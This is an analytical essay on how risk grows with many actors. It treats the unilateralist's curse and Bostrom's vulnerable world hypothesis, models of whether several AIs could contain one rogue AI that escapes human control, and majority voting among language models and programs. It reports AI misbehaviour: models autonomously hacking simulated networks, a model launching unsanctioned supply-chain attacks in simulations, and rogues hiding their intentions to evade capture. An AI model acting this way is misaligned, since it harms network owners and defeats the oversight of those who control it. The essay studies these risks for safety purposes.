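The idea comes from the "winner's curse" in auctions. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winning bidder may well have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, an initiative has a true value V, and each of N actors sees V plus a random error. An actor goes ahead if its estimate is positive. If V is negative, the chance that any one actor goes ahead by mistake is p = 1 − F(−V), where F gives the probability that the error is below a given value. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is the weakest-link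 formula.

If the initiative's true value is −1 and actors' errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a single actor goes ahead 16% of the time. The first row of the table shows how quickly the chance that at least one actor goes ahead grows with the number of actors, and the other rows show the same for worse initiatives.

| True value | One actor | At least one of five | At least one of twenty |
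|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | 58% | 97% |
| −2 | 2.3% | 11% | 37% |
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 2.7% |

The actors in this model are unselfish and their errors are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic.

The curse is strongest for actions that are only somewhat harmful. With a thousand independent actors, the harm would have to be about 4.3 times the standard deviation of their errors to keep the chance that any of them acts within 1%. Well-meaning actors seem unlikely to misjudge the release of a deadly pathogen, because the harm is so obvious. They might more easily misjudge whether to publish dangerous research or release a model that could help someone else build a weapon.

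A similar problem arises when any one actor can block a joint effort by refusing to take part, as with a treaty that every signatory has to ratify. If all AI developers had to join a pause for it to work, one developer that underestimated the danger could make it fail.

### Remedies and objections

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in such situations become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. The actors could start by sharing data and arguments. But they may not know who the others are, and if they disagree about whether to reveal dangerous information, sharing it could cause the harm they want to avoid.

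Actors can also correct for the curse without communicating. A sensible bidder asks what the item is probably worth if everyone else has bid less, and an actor can likewise ask what the initiative is worth if everyone else thinks it is a bad idea. When true values are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the best rule is to go ahead only if one's estimate is above 0.54 with two actors, or above 1 with four. At a true value of −1, this rule cuts the chance that at least one of four actors goes ahead from 50% to 9%. An initiative with a true value of +1 would still happen 94% of the time.

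The third remedy is to defer to a group or an institution. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would bring the risk of a wrong decision back to 16%, however many actors there are. A majority vote lowers it further, to 3.1% with five voters and less than 0.01% with twenty. The vote replaces a weakest-link structure with a threshold structure, because at least three of the five voters must now be wrong. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of American microbiologists, who paused research on recombinant DNA in 1974 until they could discuss its safety together. The pause held until scientists agreed on guidelines at a conference at Asilomar the following year.

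It isn't clear who should vote. People who thought an initiative was a bad idea may never have acquired the ability to carry it out, so a vote among those who can act may lean towards action. Such a vote would also exclude the millions of people the decision might affect.

A more basic objection is that acting alone seems to have often turned out well in the past. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American policy in Vietnam, although most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the principle might not have improved matters in the past, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against them. Bostrom and colleagues reply to the objection that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that scholars in past centuries were often too deferential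 to authority, so the curse may have pushed them closer to the right amount of independence.

The historical objection is a good reason not to make conformity a general habit. It is a weaker argument against restraint when an act could kill hundreds of millions of people, since the benefits of past dissent came mostly from acts with far smaller downsides. A more serious problem is that the remedies restrain only people who want to do good and are willing to defer.

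### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Some people want to cause destruction, and new technology could let them cause more of it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. In that case, governments could not have kept the method secret for long and could hardly have removed the materials from everyday life.

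The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, the world can't reliably solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. A few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in global economic output of more than half, lasting over a decade.

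Two of Bostrom's examples differ mainly in how many attacks it would take to destroy civilisation. In both, a team of five people with some skill needs a year to build a weapon. If the weapon is one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, and civilisation might not be in danger. If it is a biological agent that could kill billions after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years.

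Weapons that each destroy one city can still be enough to cause a catastrophe if they are very easy to make. If ten million people could build a bomb and one in 50,000 of them used one, about 200 cities would be lost. Here k is large, but so many people can build a bomb that the number of attacks reaches it.

Bostrom lists four possible ways to make a vulnerable world stable: restricting technology, narrowing the range of people's motives, extremely effective policing and effective global governance. He sees only limited promise in the first two. Changing motives is hard because it has to work on almost everyone who would otherwise do harm. If on average ten people would use a weapon that needs only one user, halving their number still leaves a 99.3% chance that somebody does. Getting the risk down to 1% would mean cutting their number a thousandfold. Bostrom does see some use for narrower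 restrictions on technology, such as having a few closely monitored companies synthesise DNA for everyone else, which would reduce the number of people able to act.

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making small groups more dangerous. He has yet to see a data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, germs, computer hacking or similar threats. He also warns that reasoning from unlikely but extreme cases can lead to bad policy. This warning seems right about the remedies, because worldwide surveillance would carry large risks of its own, while the danger it addresses may never appear. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

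### What one AI system can do alone

Something close to the data series that Hanson asked for now exists for computer hacking, although it measures ability in tests, not damage done. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks and has AI models attack them without human help. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, was the first to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

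By December, two OpenAI models had beaten Zero Energy, a network with stronger security controls than the April network and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. Twelve successes in twelve runs suggest a true success rate of at least 78% on this network, with 95% confidence.

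The test was easier than a real attack because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Even so, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has told organisations to reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

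Tests by Irregular, which evaluates AI models for security risks, gave more mixed results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the model could consistently find and exploit serious weaknesses in a range of targets, enough to pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. It scored 52% on evasion, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If that score reflects how well a model can avoid detection, the model had become much better at breaking in without becoming better at hiding, which the argument about the secret pathogen depends on.

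The number of people who can use such abilities also matters. In July 2026 AISI found that models whose weights anyone can download were closer to the best models than in its 2025 evaluations, when they trailed by 6 to 10 months. It warned that this finding did not show whether they would match the latest jumps in hacking ability. If they do, many more people will have such a system and be able to remove its safeguards.

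There is less evidence about how often a system would attack without being told to. In September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra engaged in unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack tampers with software or services that its victims rely on. This finding is a reason not to assume that p is negligible, but the real-world rate may differ from the rate in simulations.

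All of this is still far from catastrophe. Breaking into one company's network is much easier than disabling many well-defended systems at once, and it is little evidence of whether an AI could obtain materials, run a laboratory and release a pathogen unnoticed. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that each step from a dangerous ability to an existential catastrophe needs its own evidence. The harm has to reach the real world and spread widely, and people have to fail both to stop it and to recover from it. Because people live in many places and circumstances, even an unprecedented disaster would not necessarily kill everyone. Devastation in Bostrom's sense would take less, since it doesn't require recovery to fail.

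These barriers also mean that each system can be less safe for the same total risk. If the world's defences stopped nine attacks in ten, each of a thousand independent systems could have a 0.01% chance of attempting one, instead of 0.001%, and the total risk would still be about 1%.

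## One rogue system against the rest: can the others contain it?

The defences against a rogue AI could include other AIs. If the well-behaved systems can overpower a rogue one before it does lasting damage, one failure is not enough to cause a catastrophe. An online essay, *"Redundant" AI alignment*, presents a small mathematical model of whether this would work. It optimistically assumes that somebody has built a superhuman AI and knows how to make it look after any given person's interests. They then run many instances, each acting for different people, and hope that the others will shut down any instance that gets out of control.

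The model has n systems, each with a capability drawn at random from the same distribution. A system of capability x fails, meaning it tries to break free of human control, with probability p(x). The others stop it if their combined power, C, is greater than x. C depends on how the others' capabilities combine, and the essay considers four possibilities.

### From no cooperation to perfect cooperation

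In the simplest version, C is the capability of the strongest other system. Only the most capable system can then escape, so the risk of catastrophe is the chance that this system goes rogue. If every system has a 5% chance of going rogue, the risk is 5% whether there are two systems or two thousand.

Adding systems raises the risk if more capable systems are more likely to go rogue. Suppose each system's capability x is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and its chance of going rogue is p(x) = 0.1x, which averages 5%. The strongest of n systems has an expected capability of n/(n + 1), so its chance of going rogue is 0.1 × n/(n + 1). That is 5% for one system, 9.1% for ten and 9.9% for a hundred, because each added system is another chance of getting a very capable leader. If more capable systems are instead safer, with p(x) = 0.1(1 − x), having ten systems lowers the risk to 0.9%. The author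 suspects that p rises with capability, since more advanced AI may have more complicated motives that are harder to align, but regards this as a guess and keeps p constant in the simulations.

In the second version, the other systems can add their capabilities together perfectly, so a rogue escapes only if it is at least as capable as all the rest combined. With evenly spread capabilities, the chance that the strongest of n systems is that far ahead is 1/(n − 1)!, where (n − 1)! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n − 1. This chance is 1 in 2 for three systems and 1 in 24 for five. With p at 5%, the risk falls from 2.5% with three systems to 0.2% with five and about one in seven million with ten.

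Real cooperation would fall somewhere in between, so the third version gives it a cost, c. A team of M systems has a strength equal to the sum of its members' capabilities divided by M^c, and the defenders choose whichever team is strongest:

C = the maximum, over M, of M^(−c) × (the sum of the M most capable others).

When c is 0, the defenders cooperate perfectly. When c is 1 or more, no team is stronger than its best member alone, so the result is the same as in the first version. If each defender has a capability of 1, M of them together have a strength of M^(1 − c).

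| Cooperation cost c | Strength of nine equal defenders | Defenders needed to match a rogue twice as capable as each of them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 32 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 1 | no number is enough |

The benefit of adding systems therefore shrinks well before c reaches 1. When c is 0.9, a thousand defenders are worth about two. Nobody knows what c would be for advanced AIs. Copies of one model might coordinate almost effortlessly, while systems owned by rival companies or governments might not even share what they know about an attack. The author treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

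### When escaping is easier than capturing

The fourth version multiplies C by a factor, a, that measures how hard it is to escape compared with how hard it is to capture. If a is above 1, the rogue is at a disadvantage beyond being outnumbered. If a is below 1, a rogue may get away even if it is not the most capable system. The author thinks a is probably below 1, because a rogue can hide its intentions until the best moment to act. The secretly prepared pathogen is an extreme case, in which the defenders may not get to act until it is too late.

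This number can change the structure of the catastrophe. If the systems are identical, with c = 0.5 and a = 0.37 (values from the middle of the author's assumptions), n − 1 defenders have a strength of 0.37 × √(n − 1) against a rogue of capability 1. That strength exceeds 1 only with at least eight defenders, so with eight systems or fewer, any one rogue can escape and the structure is weakest-link. The results below assume p is 5%.

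| Number of systems | Risk if all the others act as defenders | Risk if only loyal systems do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 19% | 19% |
| 8 | 34% | 34% |
| 9 | 0% | 7.1% |
| 10 | 0% | 1.2% |
| 12 | 0% | 0.02% |

The middle column follows the author's formula, which counts every other system as a defender, even those that have gone rogue. The right-hand column drops that assumption but still assumes that rogues act separately and that the loyal systems can deal with them one at a time. Containment then needs eight loyal systems, so with eight or more systems in total, catastrophe takes n − 7 failures. Up to eight systems, k stays at one and each addition raises the risk. After that, each addition raises k by one and can only lower the risk. On these numbers, a world with several comparable AIs is more dangerous than a world with either one or a dozen. The turning point depends on a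 and c, whose values are guesses, so it could be anywhere.

The author points to two complications that the model leaves out. Rogues might conceal their plans and help one another, which a later section takes up. The draws might also not be independent. Systems that share capabilities because they use similar methods are easier to contain, since no one system gets far ahead. A shared flaw makes containment harder, because the defenders go rogue along with the attacker. With ten systems in the right-hand column, catastrophe takes three failures. If half of the failures come from a common cause, as in the mixture described earlier, the risk is 3.1% instead of 1.2%, and adding more systems cannot bring it below 2.5%. This is a serious problem for the essay's plan to run many instances of the same AI.

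### When one system pulls ahead

Suppose ten systems start equal, with a = 1. Nine of them double their capability every year and the tenth doubles every six months, so the ratio of its capability to that of each other system doubles every year. If the nine cooperate perfectly, they can contain it until it is nine times as capable as each of them, which takes 3.2 years. If c is 0.5, they can contain it for 1.6 years, and if c is 0.9, for about four months.

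Doubling the number of defenders from nine to eighteen postpones the breakaway by 1 − c years, which is a whole year under perfect cooperation but only about five weeks when c is 0.9. A system that keeps a steady lead in growth rate will therefore eventually break away from any fixed number of defenders. This does not by itself mean catastrophe, because the leader may be well behaved. But the world's safety then depends on that one system, and the risk of catastrophe is again its own p.

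The author expects leads to widen even if no system has a permanent advantage. If systems improve at random moments and every improvement adds the same amount, their capabilities end up roughly normally distributed, and a system far ahead of the rest is rare. If every improvement instead multiplies capability, the distribution is close to log-normal, with a long tail of unusually capable systems. The spread then grows with time, because systems that happen to get ahead gain more from each later improvement. It would grow faster if a system that had just improved were more likely to improve again, and more slowly if recent progress used up the easy ideas.

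The simulations use a beta prior for p, B(1, 19), with a mean of 5%, and a uniform prior between 0 and 1 for c. The logarithm of a has a normal prior with mean −1 and variance 1, which gives the rogue the advantage 84% of the time. The simulations also assume log-normal capabilities. In an early scenario, the logarithm of capability has a mean and variance of 1, so a system one standard deviation above the median is 2.7 times as capable as the median. In a later scenario both are 10, and such a system is about 24 times as capable.

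The author reports that, in the early scenario, the risk of catastrophe is at most 15% with ten systems and at most 1% with 200, both with 95% confidence. In the later scenario, risks above 10% remain quite likely even with 200 systems. The author concludes that redundancy is worth recommending while superhuman AI is in its early stages, but may quickly lose its value.

The encouraging half of this result is weaker than it looks. Under the same prior for p, the risk from a single unrestrained system has a 95% upper bound of 14.6%, so ten systems are no safer than one by this measure. The figure for 200 systems is also hard to reconcile with the stated priors. In a typical early draw, the strongest of 200 has a capability of about 40. With c at 0.5, the other 199 have a combined capability of about 70, but the median value of a reduces this to 26, so the strongest can escape and the risk is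 at least p. A rough calculation over all the priors suggests this happens about half the time, which would put the upper bound above 10%. Perhaps the simulations used more favourable settings than the ones listed. The discouraging half seems sound, because a wider spread of capabilities helps the leader against the rest whatever the exact settings.

The model also treats p as fixed, although AI systems increasingly help to build and check their successors. EleutherAI, a research group, has modelled this as a contest between cooperative and uncooperative AI labour. In its model, both kinds reproduce themselves equally well given equal resources, because each can copy the other's strategies. But cooperative systems sometimes produce uncooperative ones by accident, and monitoring catches and corrects only some misbehaviour.

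Under EleutherAI's central estimates, the uncooperative share settles at about 25%, well above the 10% that the group treats as high risk. Halving the accident rate, or making detection and repair three to six times as effective, would bring the share just below 10%. The ease of evading detection matters less in this model than the accident rate. The 25% may be too high, since EleutherAI assumes that all misbehaviour tends to reproduce itself, which is not true today. If the figure is even roughly right, though, calculations that start from p = 5% are too optimistic about later generations.

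### How far apart leading models are

The size of the gaps between real systems determines whether the early or the later scenario is closer to the truth. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Among models released by May 2026, the best from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta were within about four points of each other, with overlapping margins of error. Epoch AI also found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and eight points since January. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

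These gaps look small, and having several companies with nearly equal models is closer to the early scenario than the later one. However, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) notes that leading companies don't always release their most capable models, so the true gap between open and closed models is probably larger. A rogue system could well be one of these unreleased models, which public rankings leave out.

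It is also unclear what a gap in months or points means for containment. Index scores cannot be used directly in the model, because two systems that each score 150 do not add up to one that scores 300. Converting a lag in months into a ratio of capabilities requires an assumption about growth. If the abilities that matter for containment double every four months, a four-month lead makes the rogue system twice as capable as each defender, and with c at 0.5 and a at 1, four defenders can match it. If those abilities double every month, the same lead makes it sixteen times as capable, and matching it takes 256 defenders.

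Containing a rogue also takes resources. A model that scores well on benchmarks can do little if it lacks computing power or permission to act, while a weaker model that controls the relevant networks might do a lot. Existing rankings therefore give some reason to think that no released model could overpower all the others, but they are poor evidence of how a real contest would go.

### An ecosystem of AIs that check one another

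Some researchers want to rely on this kind of mutual restraint. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, argue that perfect alignment is mathematically impossible and that people should make use of misalignment instead. They propose "agentic neurodivergence", in which developers give AIs different aims and ways of reasoning. One agent might try to bring about the best outcomes while another follows strict rules and a third seeks the truth. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) compares the result to a natural ecosystem, where diversity brings resilience. If one system became harmful, the others would counterbalance it.

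The impossibility claim rests on the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. In the paper's Supplementary Information, Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues imagine an AI agent that runs some other program in the background. The agent's answers settle if that program stops and keep changing if it doesn't. A method that could always determine whether an agent's behaviour would settle could therefore solve the halting problem, so no such method exists.

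This rules out a test that works on every conceivable AI, but a developer needs assurance only about the AI it has built. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, but point out that engineers can still build AIs from parts with proven properties. Engineers could also attach a filter that judges each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. It is hard to write a judge that captures what people value, but that is a different problem from Turing's halting problem. The halting argument also gives no reason to expect the proposed remedy, a group of AIs, to be more controllable than a single AI, because Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues acknowledge that it makes steering an AI impossible in the same sense.

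The supplement also claims that if the agents' objectives are "orthogonal", the chance that all of them adopt harmful behaviour falls exponentially as their number grows. This is the best-shot formula, p^n, which assumes the agents fail independently, and different objectives do not guarantee that. With twenty independent agents and p at 5%, the chance that all of them turn harmful is about 10^−26, but the chance that at least one does is 64%. The first figure is the risk of catastrophe only if a single well-behaved agent could hold off the other nineteen. The number of well-behaved agents needed depends on a, c and the gaps in capability, none of which the proposal estimates. Giving agents deliberately unusual aims might also raise each one's p, which would add little risk if catastrophe requires all of them to fail, but a great deal if one failure is enough.

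Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues ran ten debates with two groups of language models on ethical questions such as euthanasia and universal basic income, producing 1,029 comments. One group contained commercial models such as ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5, along with a human expert who tried to provoke them into abandoning human-centred values. The other contained open models, two of which were instructed to act as provocateurs. The researchers counted a change of opinion when an index of the meaning, tone and complexity of a model's comments fell below a threshold. The open models changed their opinions often, while the commercial models rarely did. The open models' comments also formed more than twelve clusters of meaning, compared with at most five for the commercial models.

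Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues take this variety as a sign of resilience, since a group that is slow to agree is less likely to settle on a harmful view. But the earlier version of the paper, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025), acknowledges that the open models faced two provocateurs and the commercial ones faced one, which probably accounts for some of the difference. The commercial models also faced a human, while the open models faced AIs.

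The debates did not test containment either, because no model had any power to stop another. Two of the open models, Qwen and Dolphin-Phi, often agreed with the provocateurs and seldom opposed them. King's College London suggests that in a real conflict, a system that is easy to influence might be easier to bring back into line, but a rogue could also recruit it. The debates tested only attempts to push models away from ordinary values, not attempts to correct a model that had already gone wrong. Hector Zenil, the paper's senior author, described the results as a proof of principle, not a finished plan for governing AI (Dolan, 2026, *Fascinating new research suggests artificial neurodivergence could help solve the AI alignment problem*).

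## Three models reading chemical hazard pages: two-out-of-three redundancy

Researchers can more easily measure whether AI systems can make up for one another's failures when the systems only have to answer a question. They can put the same question to several models, take the majority answer and count how often it is wrong. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues did this in *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) with three models that read official web pages about chemicals and listed the hazards.

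A failure here is a wrong list from one of the three models, so n is 3. The harmful outcome is a wrong list from the whole system, which normally takes two failures, so k is 2. Engineers call this arrangement two-out-of-three or triple modular redundancy.

### When a vote beats a single model

Suppose each model fails independently with probability p. With n = 3 and k = 2, the formula for threshold structures puts the risk that the majority is wrong at 3p²(1 − p) + p³, which simplifies to

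3p² − 2p³.

If p is 5%, this is the 0.7% found earlier, about a seventh of a single model's risk. The reduction in risk is

p − (3p² − 2p³) = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p),

which is positive only when p is below one half. Models that are wrong 60% of the time produce a majority that is wrong 65% of the time.

This compares the vote with a typical member, but someone who owns three models could simply use the best one. If the models fail with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the vote beats model 1 only when

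p₁/(1 − p₁) > p₂/(1 − p₂) × p₃/(1 − p₃).

The left side is the odds that model 1 fails, and the right side is the product of the other two models' odds of failing. The vote helps when only model 1 is wrong and hurts when only model 1 is right. If the other two each fail 20% of the time, adding them improves on model 1 only if model 1 fails more than 5.9% of the time.

### A voter that can fail, and causes that models share

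Something has to compare the answers, and it can go wrong too. If the voter fails with probability v, the system is wrong when the voter fails, or when the voter works but at least two models fail:

v + (1 − v)(3p² − 2p³).

The voter and the group of models form a weakest-link structure, so the system fails if either one fails. Adding models can therefore never bring the risk below v, the voter's failure rate. When each model fails 5% of the time (p = 5%), a voter that fails more than 4.3% of the time makes the whole system worse than a single model.

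The formula also assumes independence. Engineers often correct for this with a beta factor, β, the share of a part's failures that come from a cause disabling every part at once. For three equally good models, the shared cause strikes with probability βp. When it doesn't strike, each model still fails independently with probability

q = (p − βp)/(1 − βp).

The risk that at least two models fail is then

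βp + (1 − βp)(3q² − 2q³),

which replaces 3p² − 2p³ in the voter's formula. With p at 5%, the risks are as follows.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Perfect voter | Voter fails 1% of the time | Voter fails 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 1.7% | 5.7% |
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 2.1% | 6.0% |
| 0.5 | 2.7% | 3.7% | 7.6% |

If only a tenth of the failures have a common cause, the risk with a perfect voter rises by half.

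When the models differ in quality, Tunctürk and colleagues define β as a share of the strongest model's failures, so the common cause cannot occur more often than the strongest model fails. If that model is nearly perfect, β hardly matters. This may be too optimistic, because a cause that misled only the two weaker models would be enough to make the vote wrong, and the formula omits such causes.

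### What happened on the chemical pages

The European Chemicals Agency publishes standard codes for each substance's hazards. In the system that Tunctürk and colleagues studied, one AI agent finds the agency's page for a substance, a second turns the page into images and a third reads off the codes. They tested the third step with GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that companies can run on their own machines.

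Each model read saved pages for nine substances, including acetone, nicotine and paracetamol, ten times each. Three of the 270 calls failed because of server errors, leaving 267. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the agency's list exactly.

No model failed on the two substances with a single hazard code. The table shows the results for the other seven, along with estimated failure rates for a mix in which 80% of pages are of this harder kind. The estimates are ranges because they depend on the statistical assumptions made before seeing the data.

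| | Failures on harder pages | Estimated failure rate for the mix |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 70 | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7 of 69 | 8.2% to 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 70 | 33.9% to 37.7% |
| Majority vote, calculated from the three models | | 3.6% to 6.2% |
| Majority vote, observed | 1 of 70 | 1.2% to 5.0% |

Voting protected against the worst model but did not clearly beat the best, GPT-5-mini, which made no mistakes. Given how often Gemini and Qwen failed on the harder pages, the odds rule implies that GPT-5-mini would have had to fail on more than 7.8% of them before a vote with independent failures could improve on it. The vote is more useful to a company that doesn't know which model is best, since a company that knew would have done at least as well with that model alone.

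The calculated figures assume a voter that fails 0.1% of the time. If the voter fails 5% of the time, the system's estimated failure rate rises to between 8.3% and 10.8%, which removes most of its advantage over Gemini, the middle model. Changing β has a much smaller effect. Raising it from 0 to 1 moves the top of the calculated range only from 6.2% to 7.2%, because GPT-5-mini had so few failures that the other models could share.

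The vote corrected 36 of the 37 errors that individual models made. The exception was an answer about acetone. A server error had removed Gemini's answer, and in such cases the system required the remaining two models to agree. One of them left out a code, so the final list did too. The system could tolerate one mistake with three answers but none with two, so k fell to 1 and the threshold structure became a weakest-link structure. The formulas above don't include this possibility.

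Gemini and Qwen never failed together on the harder runs, though if their failures were independent they should have done so on about three. This is only weak evidence that different models have usefully different weaknesses, because all seven of Gemini's failures were on one substance and Qwen's were on three others. If chance alone had decided which substances each model found hard, there would still have been a four-in-seven chance that they had none in common.

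Because of the same clustering, the 267 calls provide much less information than 267 separate tests would. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted substances instead of runs, the estimated failure rate was 0.4% to 33.5% for GPT-5-mini and 4.8% to 40.7% for the calculated vote. Those ranges overlap so much that the data don't show which is better. The nine substances were also not a random sample, and the models may have remembered some of the codes from training instead of reading them.

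Tunctürk and colleagues chose values for v and β without measuring either. Standard tests of AI agents would not have supplied β. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve measures of how consistently and safely an agent behaves, but each covers only one agent.

### Twenty-seven programs for one missile defence

Software engineers hoped to use the same kind of vote long before language models existed. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and a voter takes the majority output. The method can be very reliable if the programs fail independently.

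Knight and Leveson tested that condition in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system. Each program used radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss their work with each other, and every program had to pass 200 test cases before entering the experiment.

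Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program. They counted any difference in the 241 outputs, or a crash, as a failure. Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time.

But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, when their individual failure rates imply only about 127 if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Communication between students at one university can't explain this, because the faults behind the shared failures affected programs from both universities.

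Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give a different answer when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer considered only one of the two possible arrangements when checking whether three points lay on a straight line. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' understanding of geometry and numerical methods, not the specification.

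Voting removed most of the failures in the experiment, although the experiment is sometimes remembered as showing that redundancy doesn't work. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson give an average failure rate of about 700 per million for single programs and 40 per million for groups of three. The textbook formula, which assumes independent failures, would have predicted about one per million, underestimating the remaining risk by a factor of nearly forty.

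Reliability also varied a lot around the average. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs. A designer certifying one particular aircraft therefore can't rely on the average across groups.

The reply was part of a heated dispute with Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming, and several of his former students. They called the programming casual and the testing inadequate, and argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own study of six programs. Of the 82 faults removed from those programs before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

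Knight and Leveson replied that different faults can still make programs fail on the same input, and that their critics' study had not tested for independence. They also noted that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' earlier experiments with published failure rates.

The critics' best evidence came from a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs written at four universities, which used a method close to their own, but it also rejected independence. Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991), a team that included both Knight and John Kelly, one of the critics, reported it in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. The critics were right that short student programs do not represent flight software well, but Knight and Leveson had claimed only that independence failed for the program they tested.

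More testing can't establish whether the models fail independently in the most dangerous uses. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence when failure rates must be extremely low.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

The programmers worked separately, so why did their programs fail together? Eckhardt and Lee (1985) gave an answer in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*: some inputs are harder than others. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of all the programs people might write that would get it wrong. Two programs picked at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

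p² + Var(θ),

where p is the average of θ and Var(θ) is its variance, a measure of how much difficulty differs between inputs. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. In any other case, programs written with no contact between their authors still fail together more often than independence predicts.

For a two-out-of-three vote, the risk is the average of 3θ² − 2θ³. The table shows how much this risk can vary even when each program fails on 5% of inputs overall.

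| Where the failures fall | Risk with a two-out-of-three vote |
|---|---|
| All inputs, each with a 5% chance of failure | 0.7% |
| Half the inputs, each with a 10% chance | 1.4% |
| A tenth of the inputs, each with a 50% chance | 5% |
| A sixteenth of the inputs, each with an 80% chance | 5.6% |

In the last row, the vote is worse than a single program even though p is only 5%. The condition that p is below one half must therefore hold for the hard inputs, which a low average failure rate doesn't guarantee.

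When difficulty is uneven, high reliability also takes many more programs. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, programs fail once in 5,000 times on average. If they failed independently, five would be enough to bring the risk below one in a billion, but with uneven difficulty it takes seventeen. In another example, the risk is lowest with seven programs and rises if more are added.

Designers can try to build programs that tend to fail on different inputs. Littlewood and colleagues describe an extension of the theory in which two teams must use different methods. The chance that both programs fail is then the product of their average failure rates, plus the covariance between how hard the inputs are for each method. If inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the programs fail together less often than they would if their failures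 were independent. A designer who combines models from different companies hopes for a similar effect.

Results from AI-written software are mixed. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the missile-defence experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using programs written by AI agents from several companies in three programming languages. Of 69 candidate programs, 48 passed the entry test. On a million inputs, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if their failures were independent. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

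Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 had no failures. The rest must have averaged about 416 failures each, slightly more than the average for a single program. The improvement therefore came from about two-thirds of the groups, and a designer would need to know whether theirs was one of them.

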